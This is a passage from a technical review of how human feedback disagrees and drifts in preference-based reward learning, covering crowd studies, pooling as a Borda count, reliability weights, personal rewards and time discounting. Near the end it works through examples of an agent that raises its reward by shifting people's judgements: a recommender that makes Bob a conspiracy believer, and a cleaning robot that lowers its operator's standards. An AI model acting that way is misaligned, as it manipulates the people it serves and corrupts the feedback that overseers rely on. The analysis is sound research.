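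Disagreements often have more than one cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which reviews disagreement about texts, notes that different groups can read an unclear item differently, so a fault in the material can look like a difference between people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two sets of chatbot replies and found a mix of underspecified requests, differences of taste and errors. A robotics project should expect a similar mix, though the proportions could be quite different.

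### Fifty people for every pair of clips

The largest of these studies on judgements of a moving body is Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues' *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. In each of ten feedback rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. Each person could choose either clip, call them equal or answer "cannot tell". In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

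Metcalf and colleagues trained the reward function on the majority answer for 100 of the 200 pairs. For comparison, they trained other agents with a simulated teacher that always chose the clip that scored higher under the task's official reward formula. In the table, 1.0 means an agent did as well as one trained directly on that formula.

| Labels | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
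| People, up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Simulated teacher, up to the last round | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| People, after the last round | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Simulated teacher, after the last round | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Until the last round the two sources of labels were about equally useful. Afterwards the agents trained by people fell behind, especially at standing.

Agreement among the people rose instead, with Fleiss' kappa across the three tasks going from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet human labels did best in the first round. After that round alone, agents trained on them scored 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01, against 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 with the simulated teacher. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that it helped to let people call two clips equal, which the simulated teacher never did.

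Having fifty votes per pair also makes low agreement less harmful than it sounds. Suppose people used only two answers and every pair split in the same proportion. A kappa of 0.1 would then mean that about two-thirds of people were on the larger side, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean about five-sixths were. With a two-thirds split, another 50 people would reach the same majority about 99% of the time, but a single person would match it only two times in three. Kappa measures agreement between individuals, so it matters more for a project with one operator per pair, and the success of these early labels doesn't show that such a project would work as well.

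Metcalf and colleagues think guidance got relatively worse as agreement rose because people can't steer an agent well once its behaviour is close to the target. They also suggest that agreement rose because later pairs more often contained one obviously better clip. Both could be true, because people can agree about obvious pairs and still be unable to make the fine distinctions needed to train a nearly finished agent. For example, the agent that learned to "walk" from human labels actually ran, with both feet off the ground.

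Standing doesn't fit this explanation so well. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than on walking or running. But their majority matched the formula least on standing, and the match improved slightly towards the end. This looks more like a shared idea of good standing that differs from the formula's than like failing skill. Since the formula also determined the score, an agent that stood exactly as people wanted could still have lost points.

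The study's design makes the gap hard to interpret for two reasons. After the first round, each agent produced its own clips, so people and the simulated teacher were no longer judging the same material. Feedback also stopped after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps, so the later scores measure how well a fixed reward function kept working.

### Keeping only the pairs on which people agree

If agreement meant quality, discarding disputed pairs would help. Metcalf and colleagues tried this with the first round's labels, using 100 pairs each time:

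| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The most disputed pairs gave the worst results, as expected. But the least disputed pairs did worse than a random selection on two tasks and about equally well on the third. A random selection includes near-ties, from which the reward function learns which differences don't matter. The comparison is rough because only 173 usable pairs remained, so the hundred most disputed and the hundred least disputed had 27 in common. It also covers only the start of training. Still, it doesn't support the common practice of filtering by agreement.

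The crowdsourcing platform didn't allow anyone to judge the same pair twice. The study therefore couldn't measure test-retest agreement, and we can't tell whether a 30–20 split came from people who held firm, opposite views or from people who were wavering.

### What pooled comparisons converge to when aims differ

With firm and opposite views, pooling acts as an election under the Borda count, the voting rule that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$. With unlimited data, every pair compared equally often and no restriction on the form of the reward function, the learned rewards rank $n$ options by their average win rate:

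$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

For example, a robot can leave the plates in the cupboard (A), stacked on the counter (B) or on the table (C). Most operators (55%) rank these A, B, C. The other 45% can't reach the cupboard and rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
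| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

A reward function can rank option B first even when most operators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that this can happen with only five people, using a vote on colours as its example.

B may well be the right answer, since nobody ranks it last. Comparisons can't show whether it is, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose a 55% majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. A then averages 0.55 and B averages 0.945. If the majority's values are instead 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority's are 0.8, 1 and 0.9, A averages 0.91 and B averages 0.505. Both cases produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such data.

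The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. B leads because it beats C easily. If more than 69% of comparisons were between A and B, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs, the fitted function would put A first. An agent that stops leaving plates on the table could therefore change the ranking of cupboard and counter without any operator changing their mind. A related weakness in elections is the clone effect, in which adding near-copies of an option changes the winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts the same problem in reward learning.

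Operators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% pretended to prefer C to B, the averages would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win.

A project can look for hidden differences in operators' aims by checking how well the pooled function fits their answers. When all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model places B 0.53 points above A, so it predicts that 37% of answers will favour A over B, but the true figure is 55%. With 200 comparisons of that pair, the gap is about five standard errors. Errors concentrated on some states, like those caused by glare in an earlier example, can also produce a poor fit, so a poor fit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the operators' aims differ.

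Methods that select which questions to ask may also work poorly when operators have different aims. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested such a method on real crowd labels. On a pen-handling task and a large maze, it did much worse than choosing questions at random. The paper suggests that the crowd had several conflicting preferences, but it does not test this.

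### When only the scale differs

People who rank states identically can still give them very different numbers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate 100 clips of simulated robots per task, for one or two tasks, with as many rating classes as they liked. The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some had classes containing only one clip.

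Pooling ratings from different scales as plain numbers makes no sense, because a 3 is the best rating on a scale from 0 to 3 but a poor one on a scale from 0 to 11.

Kharyal and colleagues' method uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each of a person's rating classes, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. An earlier method needs fixed boundaries between classes and pulls all the clips in a class towards the same total. With human ratings, the new method led to faster learning and higher returns on both tasks.

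The study trained a separate reward function for each participant, so it doesn't show how well the method would combine different people's judgements. One way to combine them is to turn each operator's ratings into comparisons between the states that operator rated, then pool the comparisons. For good-or-bad labels, the equivalent is a separate threshold for each operator. The project can estimate each threshold from the states that everyone judges, or from the operator's overall share of "good" labels if all operators saw a similar mix of states.

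### Majority votes and weights for reliability

When operators want the same thing but differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best operator alone. If three operators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. The best weights for such votes are the log-odds of being right, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which gives 2.20 for the skilled operator and 0.41 for each of the others. The skilled operator then outvotes the other two, and accuracy rises to 90%.

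Usually nobody knows $q$ in advance. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates it from the labels. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and measures how often each operator agrees with that guess. It then uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used a faster related method, which gives more weight to operators whose answers tend to agree with those of others. In simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, training on the weighted labels usually produced better walking robots than training on majority votes. The advantage was largest when skill varied a lot within the crowd. Chhan and colleagues call the results preliminary. The method assumes independent errors, so operators who all misread the same bad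 camera angle would get high weights for agreeing with one another.

Both methods need several people to judge the same items. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a weight for each operator together with the reward function. The weight multiplies the reward difference, like the personal reliability $\beta$ introduced earlier, but it can be negative. A negative weight reverses that operator's answers, which would be useful if the operator had mixed up the two keys.

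Hosseini and colleagues tested the new method with four simulated teachers, one of which favoured the worse clip. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, their agent succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, the label filter described earlier, succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE, which has no defence against wrong labels, stayed near zero. RIME wasn't designed for a teacher who is consistently wrong. In another test, with two reliable teachers, two random ones and one that gave reversed labels, a version of Dawid–Skene reached a return of about 850 and later became unstable, while the new method held about 950.

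Reversing the reward function and every weight together doesn't change any predicted choice, so the labels alone can't show which side is right. The method follows the majority. In simulations, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones. With one reliable teacher and three reversed ones, it failed in all 200 runs.

Reliability weights are dangerous when operators have different aims, because they treat a minority as incompetent. In the plates example, the 45% minority match the majority's answer on only one of the three pairs. Dawid–Skene, starting from the majority vote, would estimate their accuracy at 33% and give them a negative weight. It would then count their preference for the counter over the table as evidence for the table, although every operator prefers the counter.

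Some projects also choose whom to ask. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines running estimates of each trainer's reliability with questions about the actions the agent is least certain about. Its preliminary results show faster learning in most tasks, including a simulation of blood-glucose control. The same caution applies if the trainers want different things.

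### Steadying the reward function itself

Xue, An and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, leave the labels alone and restrain the reward function. Their network first turns each state and action into a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables, and then turns a sample from it into a reward. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \phi\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{hidden distribution}\,\|\,\text{standard normal})$$

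The second term pulls every input towards the same fixed distribution, which narrows the range of the rewards and limits how far a few odd labels can move them. Xue and colleagues expected a small $\phi$ to work best, but performance kept improving up to 100, the largest value they report. On a running task, the return rose from about 200 with $\phi=1$ to nearly 600 with $\phi=100$. They also average several such networks, giving more weight to those whose hidden distribution is furthest from the fixed one, because they treat this distance as a sign of confidence.

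With 100 simulated annotators, the standard method scored about 500 on Walker, compared with 1,000 with a perfect teacher. Adding the new method raised the score to nearly 1,000. The gain was clear with 10 annotators and largest with 100.

Despite the paper's title, all the annotators judged by the same true reward. They differed in how often they made mistakes, how short-sighted they were and how readily they called two clips equal. The experiment therefore supports using the method when annotators differ in skill and, to some extent, in scale. It doesn't test the method on annotators with different aims, and Xue and colleagues describe work on differing intentions as a separate line of research.

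### A distribution of rewards for each state

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a spread of values for each option in place of a single number. In the simpler version, each option has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a probability. A large $\sigma$ marks an option whose value depends on something the data don't record. The method also gives an overall score, $r^2$, the share of the variation in value that the options themselves explain.

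They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the method's input didn't include which criterion they had used. $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop reveals the hidden difference in instructions, though 0.53 would have been hard to interpret without the other two values.

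An agent can use the spread to be cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful reply to a safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers scored replies by the low end of the distribution, the best version cut this to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without that caution, the models that learned a distribution did slightly worse than the ordinary one. In the plates example, a cautious robot would probably choose the counter, which nobody ranks last.

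*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar discount to an agent's rewards wherever annotators disagree. Its annotations were written by hand for the experiment, so it provides no evidence about real operators. The spread of annotations doesn't show what each person wants, so a robot that serves one person at a time needs more specific information.

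### A separate reward for each operator

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give each person a reward function without training each one from scratch. A network summarises every clip as a list of numbers. The method subtracts the rejected clip's numbers from the preferred clip's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's reward is a weighted mix of the directions, and a few dozen answers are enough to estimate the weights.

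One test used a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, and each simulated user wanted a different job done, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of a new user's choices that the reward function predicted, and the second is how often the robot did the job that user wanted.

| Number of possible aims | One pooled reward | Personal rewards, trained with operator identities | Personal rewards, trained without them |
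|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% / 27% | 100% / 83% | 90% / 33% |
| 3 | 53% / 18% | 84% / 80% | 83% / 24% |
| 4 | 55% / 0% | 78% / 66% | 72% / 5% |

Pooling the operators' judgements into one ranking did no better than guessing. When two groups want different jobs done first, a single ranking can satisfy only one of them.

Kalra and colleagues stress that their method works without operator identities. That is fair for predicting choices, but in the kitchen the robots trained this way performed nearly as badly as the pooled one. With three aims, the two personal versions predicted choices about equally well, but one succeeded 80% of the time and the other 24%. The versions also summarise clips differently, so identities may not explain the whole gap. Even so, these results are another reason to store an operator code with each label.

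*PrefMoE* (Hosseini et al., 2026) combines several reward models to handle the conflicting labels that crowds give to robot clips. The mix depends on the clip, so two people with opposite views of the same clip would still get the same reward.

### When pooling is the better choice

Learning a separate reward for each operator takes more labels than learning a shared one. Suppose four operators each give ten labels to one kind of state, and about half are "good". One operator's own average has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and the pooled average has one of 8. The pooled average is the better estimate of that operator's view unless their view differs from the group's by more than about 14 points. With 100 labels each, this threshold falls to about 4 points. A mixed-effects model, like the one for splitting variance by source, places each operator's estimate between their own average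 and the group's, and closer to their own as they give more labels.

Theory also supports pooling in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank options by average value if the hidden influences are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Ordinary slips and passing moods may come close to meeting these conditions if the project shuffles its states. The cupboard doesn't meet them, because its value depends on who is judging far more than the counter's does. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) adds that if the pooled answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest learned reward also beats every other option in a majority vote. The check for misfit described above tests whether the answers follow that model.

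*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that pooled training respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. This result is less useful than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is just that one evaluator, who may not be typical.

Pooling operators' judgements at least preserves unanimous preferences if the reward function can take any form. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), the Borda count never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it. This guarantee can fail when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case in which every voter prefers one option and the standard method still ranks it lower. A project with a very simple reward model should check how the model ranks some pairs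 on which all its operators agree.

A robot shared by a household can follow only one policy at a time, so learning separate rewards only postpones the choice between them. The project could maximise the average reward or the reward of whoever is worst off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists the second rule among several alternatives to pooling. Both rules need a common scale for how much different people care, which comparisons don't provide. It may be simpler to ask the household where the plates should go and write the answer into the instruction.

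For a question of fact, such as whether a plate is broken, the natural choice is to pool the operators' labels with reliability weights. For a question of taste, the project can hold out some of each operator's labels, fit one pooled reward function and one with personal terms to the rest, and check which better predicts the held-out labels. If the personal version does better for only one of the four operators, talking to that operator will probably be more useful than a more complicated model.

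## Separating a change of mind from noise over days and weeks

Operators also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Suppose someone labels an image of a table with stacked plates "good" in March and, under the same instructions, labels the same image "bad" in April. Something about the operator or the conditions must have changed, but we can't tell what from the two labels alone.

If one of the labels is a random mistake, the dates don't matter, and the project should keep both labels and collect more, because random mistakes average out. If the operator learned the task in the meantime, for example by seeing stacks of plates fall over, the April label is better, and early labels of such tables should get little or no weight.

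The operator may also have simplified their rule, from checking the plates, crumbs and cutlery in March to checking only whether the table looks empty in April. If boredom caused this, the older labels are better. Lastly, the operator may have come to value something else, such as keeping plates out of a toddler's reach. In that case the March label was right at the time, but a robot that serves this person now should follow the April one. The project should still keep the March labels of broken glass, because the operator hasn't changed their mind about those.

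### Choosing between the same patients again

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate changes of mind from noise. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get a kidney. Each patient's description listed eight facts, such as the years of life the patient would gain and the number of people who depended on them. A session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and the results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three.

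Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled to disguise them. In the two easiest pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each. For every pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the pair came up}}$$

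Someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 showings scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer in 6 to 20% of showings, depending on the pair, and did so more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other.

These rates understate how inconsistent the answers are. A person who tossed a coin every time would score 0.66 on average over six showings and 0.62 over ten, rather than 0.5, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. Someone who independently departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives different answers on two occasions 32% of the time, the same rate of change as in the three-day retest described earlier. The measure combines repeats within a session with repeats between sessions, so it can't separate slips from slower changes.

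The second measure, model stability, tracks changes in the rule behind a person's answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each person's 60 choices in each session, which gave a weight to every fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random choices. They measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance with Cohen's kappa, applied here to models instead of people. Agreement was slightly lower between models from sessions further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

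Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two models fitted to the same person's answers can differ even if the person's rule is fixed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in two smaller studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger one, which analysed 52 people, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of choices. Models fitted to a simulated judge who always applied the same rule agreed on about 89%. More than half of the apparent change therefore came from the fitting.

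Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed their rules, but a person with a fixed rule who makes ordinary slips would also fall below 89%, because the simulated judge never slipped. A fairer baseline would be a simulated judge that slips as often as the real person does within a session.

Carelessness doesn't explain the changed answers well either. On one hard pair, participants in the larger study averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The software also asked them to confirm each choice, and they reversed fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. Answers changed most often when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own priorities. Boerstler and colleagues point out that participants may be indifferent between such patients, and so could choose differently each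 time without changing their minds. An "equal" button would have recorded that indifference.

### Four groups of people

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | How the fitted rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple at first, then simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at first, then simpler |
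| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most complex, with large shifts in the weights |

People in the first two groups came to rely more on the fact they considered most important. This could be because they got tired or because they worked out what mattered to them, and their choices fit both explanations.

The last group is harder to interpret. Its weights shifted a great deal, but erratic answers also make fitted weights shift. The reported rise in this group's shift over the sessions isn't further evidence of a change of mind, because the measure is a running total of squared changes and can't go down. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have answered more randomly, and this group did answer faster than the third group.

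People with less stable judgements were harder to predict. When each person had their own neural Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With one shared language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 0.05. However, the shared model made more errors for every group, so the smaller difference is no reason to prefer it.

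Neither difference shows that people changed their minds, because random slips also limit a model's accuracy. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, no model can predict more than 80% of their answers. The trend over time is better evidence. Keswani and colleagues trained personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four tests, the error for the least stable group rose with the number of choices since training. Slips at a constant rate would not cause this. But the rise was modest, and by the paper's regression, the error of a model trained on the first session rose by roughly 4 percentage points over the next four sessions.

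Either these people's rules were changing or their answers were becoming more erratic. Comparing their answers to the two showings within each session could help to decide which. If those answers matched as often in the last session as in the first, growing carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

### From described patients to images of a table

The 6 to 20% range comes from participants who read every fact in words and numbers, so it is not an estimate for images of an environment. None of them changed an answer because they had missed a cup behind a bowl, as someone judging an image might. They were also lay people deciding about invented patients, and no agent was improving while they judged. Even five sessions took only about eight days, while a robotics project may collect labels for months.

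Model stability is also difficult to calculate from camera images. A simulator can supply a list of eight facts, such as the number of plates on the table and their distance from the edge, but with real images someone would have to record those facts first.

The link between close calls and changed answers is more likely to carry over, since slight preferences were also less stable in the three-day retest. If so, labels will change most for half-cleared tables and hardly at all for empty or wrecked ones. Half-cleared tables are also the ones that show where an operator's threshold lies, so a project should include plenty of borderline states among its repeats and report their stability separately.

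### Agreement and the time between labels

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students who spoke Setswana as their first language judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. They worked through a training batch and seven main batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. The study used Randolph's version of kappa, which sets chance agreement at one in five when there are five labels, so the raw agreement is easy to recover:

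| Time between the first and last label of a tweet | Tweets | Kappa | Matching pairs of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

In the main batches no student labelled the same tweet twice, so the table compares different people and can't show whether anyone's judgement changed within days.

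The time gap may also reflect how busy and bored the students were. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last. The later batches coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester, and by then two of the students were giving the longer runs of identical labels mentioned earlier. Busy, bored students would have spread out their work and judged less carefully, so agreement would have fallen as the gap grew even if the gap itself had no effect. Harder tweets are an unlikely explanation, because agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets.

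The 98% figure is suspicious too. The paper describes the line between negative and neutral as ambiguous in these tweets, so independent readers should disagree about some of them. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but people who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may be sitting in the same room and talking.

A project could test whether closeness in time itself raises agreement by choosing at random which states all its operators judge in the same hour and which they judge on different days of the same week. If agreement were still higher for the states judged in the same hour, that would show that it does.

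The study recommends that all annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. This would probably raise agreement, but labels can also agree because the same temporary influence affected every annotator. Testing whether judgements last for weeks requires some labels made weeks apart, so the study's suggestion to relabel a small fixed set at the start of every batch is more useful here.

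### Giving older labels less weight

If operators' standards have really moved, the simplest remedy is to let old labels count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for comparisons used to train language models. If $t_i$ is the time step of comparison $i$ and $T$ is the present, they minimise

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P(\text{recorded choice } i)$$

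where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability under the current reward function. With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a project collects the same number of labels on each of 100 days and trains on day 101 with $\gamma = 0.95$. A label from day 100 has a weight of 1, a label from day 51 has a weight of 0.08, and a label from day 1 has a weight of 0.006. If operators called a kind of state good 80% of the time in the first 50 days and 40% of the time afterwards, the plain average is 60% and the weighted average is 43%. With a threshold of 0.5, the weighted average means the agent no longer gets a bonus for the state.

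Giving recent labels more weight makes the average less precise. It is about as precise as a plain average over 39 days of labels, so its standard error is 1.6 times as large as with equal weights. If the operators were merely tired in the last two weeks, the weighting also distorts the average, because those 14 days supply 14% of the labels but 52% of the weight. Choosing $\gamma$ by how well the model predicts the newest labels doesn't help, because the model is then judged against labels the operators gave while tired.

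When most preferences reversed shortly before the end of the data, Son and colleagues' weighting method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary training. It did about as well as ordinary training when nothing had changed. But the researchers simulated the changes, for instance by switching from one program's preferences to another's, and scored every method against the latest preferences. The tests therefore show that weighting can follow a known change, but not whether a project should follow a particular change.

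Alternatively, a project can train a separate reward function on each month's labels, or use only the labels in a recent window. In one of Son and colleagues' simulations, a window eventually did about as well as gradual weighting but took longer to train. Separate fits are imprecise, with standard errors about three times as large when the labels are split into ten equal periods. A shared function with a small adjustment for each period is usually better, and the adjustments show when the change happened.

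Both approaches treat all old labels alike, although an operator who has become strict about stacked plates may feel the same about broken glass as before. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) introduces a more selective method for choosing which chatbot reply to show a user. When a prediction is worse than usual for that user, the method lowers confidence only in the features behind the error, which makes it more likely to try alternatives there. In simulations where users' tastes changed, it beat windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 points.

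But this method also reacts to slips. It tracks each user's recent error by giving the newest error 70% of the weight. If the running error is 0.1 and one careless rating produces an error of 0.6, the running error rises to $0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.6=0.45$. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent corrects itself after the first error following each change of preference, its expected number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes. The proof has a similar limitation because it assumes that the feedback reveals the right action, so an operator's slip would look like another change.

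### Asking for the reason

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone's choices changed, and need to ask for their reasons as well. A project could show an operator the image again with both of their earlier labels, in random order and without dates, and ask which one they stand by and why. An answer like "I didn't see the crack" suggests a slip, and one like "stacks like that fall over" suggests the operator has learned something.

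In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used a related question to train robots. People comparing two robot recordings named the qualities they were judging, such as speed or carefulness, and chose a winner on each. A single model learned to score recordings on any named quality. Across six tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, the resulting robots did 38 percentage points better than robots trained on success labels or overall preferences.

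Torne and colleagues' format would help explain why an operator's answers change, though they didn't test whether the answers were stable over time. If an operator still says clip 1 is faster and clip 2 is more careful, but now prefers clip 2 overall, they have probably started to value care more. If they now say clip 2 is faster, they probably misperceived something on one of the occasions. Torne and colleagues also expect the named qualities to become more detailed as the robot improves, so a new quality on the list doesn't always mean the operator has new values.

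People's accounts of their own reasons are not fully reliable. In the kidney study, the participants with the most stable answers seemed to use only a few facts but reported that more facts mattered. A stated reason is better evidence when it also predicts the operator's labels on new states.

### Which version of the person should count

Suppose that an operator has truly changed their mind. Somebody still has to decide whether the robot should follow the old judgement or the new one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this problem with the model introduced earlier, in which the person's reward parameter $\theta$ changes along with the state. The paper calls the model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each $\theta$ can rate the same action differently, so the agent needs a rule for whose ratings to add up. These are six of the eight rules that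 the paper compares:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The agent can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the start | Later improvements in judgement don't count |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count |
| The one they would have had without the agent | Anything the person learns from the agent doesn't count |
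| One chosen version's | Somebody has to justify the choice |
| Every version's, compared with the agent doing nothing | The agent may never be allowed to act |

In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first showing, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and each later showing earns 100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment, the total from showing him conspiracy theories is positive from the third step onwards.

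A cleaning robot could similarly change the judgements it learns from. Suppose thorough cleaning earns 5 points a day. Quick cleaning earns 2 points a day for the first three days, but then the operator gets used to the crumbs and gives it 6 for finishing early. Over ten days, thorough cleaning earns 50 points and quick cleaning earns 48. Over twenty days, thorough cleaning earns 100 and quick cleaning earns 108, so a robot that plans further ahead would lower the operator's standards. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because it follows from maximising the score.

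Planning over a shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately but do harm later. Retraining on fresh labels may not help either because, as the paper explains, a person whose preferences have already shifted may confirm the new preferences. Operators who never watch the robot can provide a comparison. If they judge a fixed set of states as strictly as before while the robot's regular operators become more lenient, the robot's behaviour is a likely cause.

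### Changes worth keeping

Training should allow for people's judgements to change. People hire teachers and therapists partly to change how they see things, and a beginner's labels are often the worst in the dataset. An agent that followed only a person's initial judgements would hold them to views they had outgrown. Keswani and colleagues therefore separate legitimate changes, such as those that come from experience and reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or wandering attention. They want training to follow only the legitimate changes.

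The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. It can't be drawn from the numbers alone, because those in Bob's example would be the same if the system were introducing him to something worthwhile that he disliked at first. But a project can look for other evidence. A change is probably an improvement if the operator now makes fewer mistakes on states with known answers, and it is probably not fatigue if it persists after a few days' rest. If an operator reviews 30 changed labels at the start of a fresh session and stands by the newer label in 25 cases, chance is a poor explanation. The project then has good reason to retrain on the newer labels for those kinds of state, unless the robot caused the change by lowering the operator's standards.
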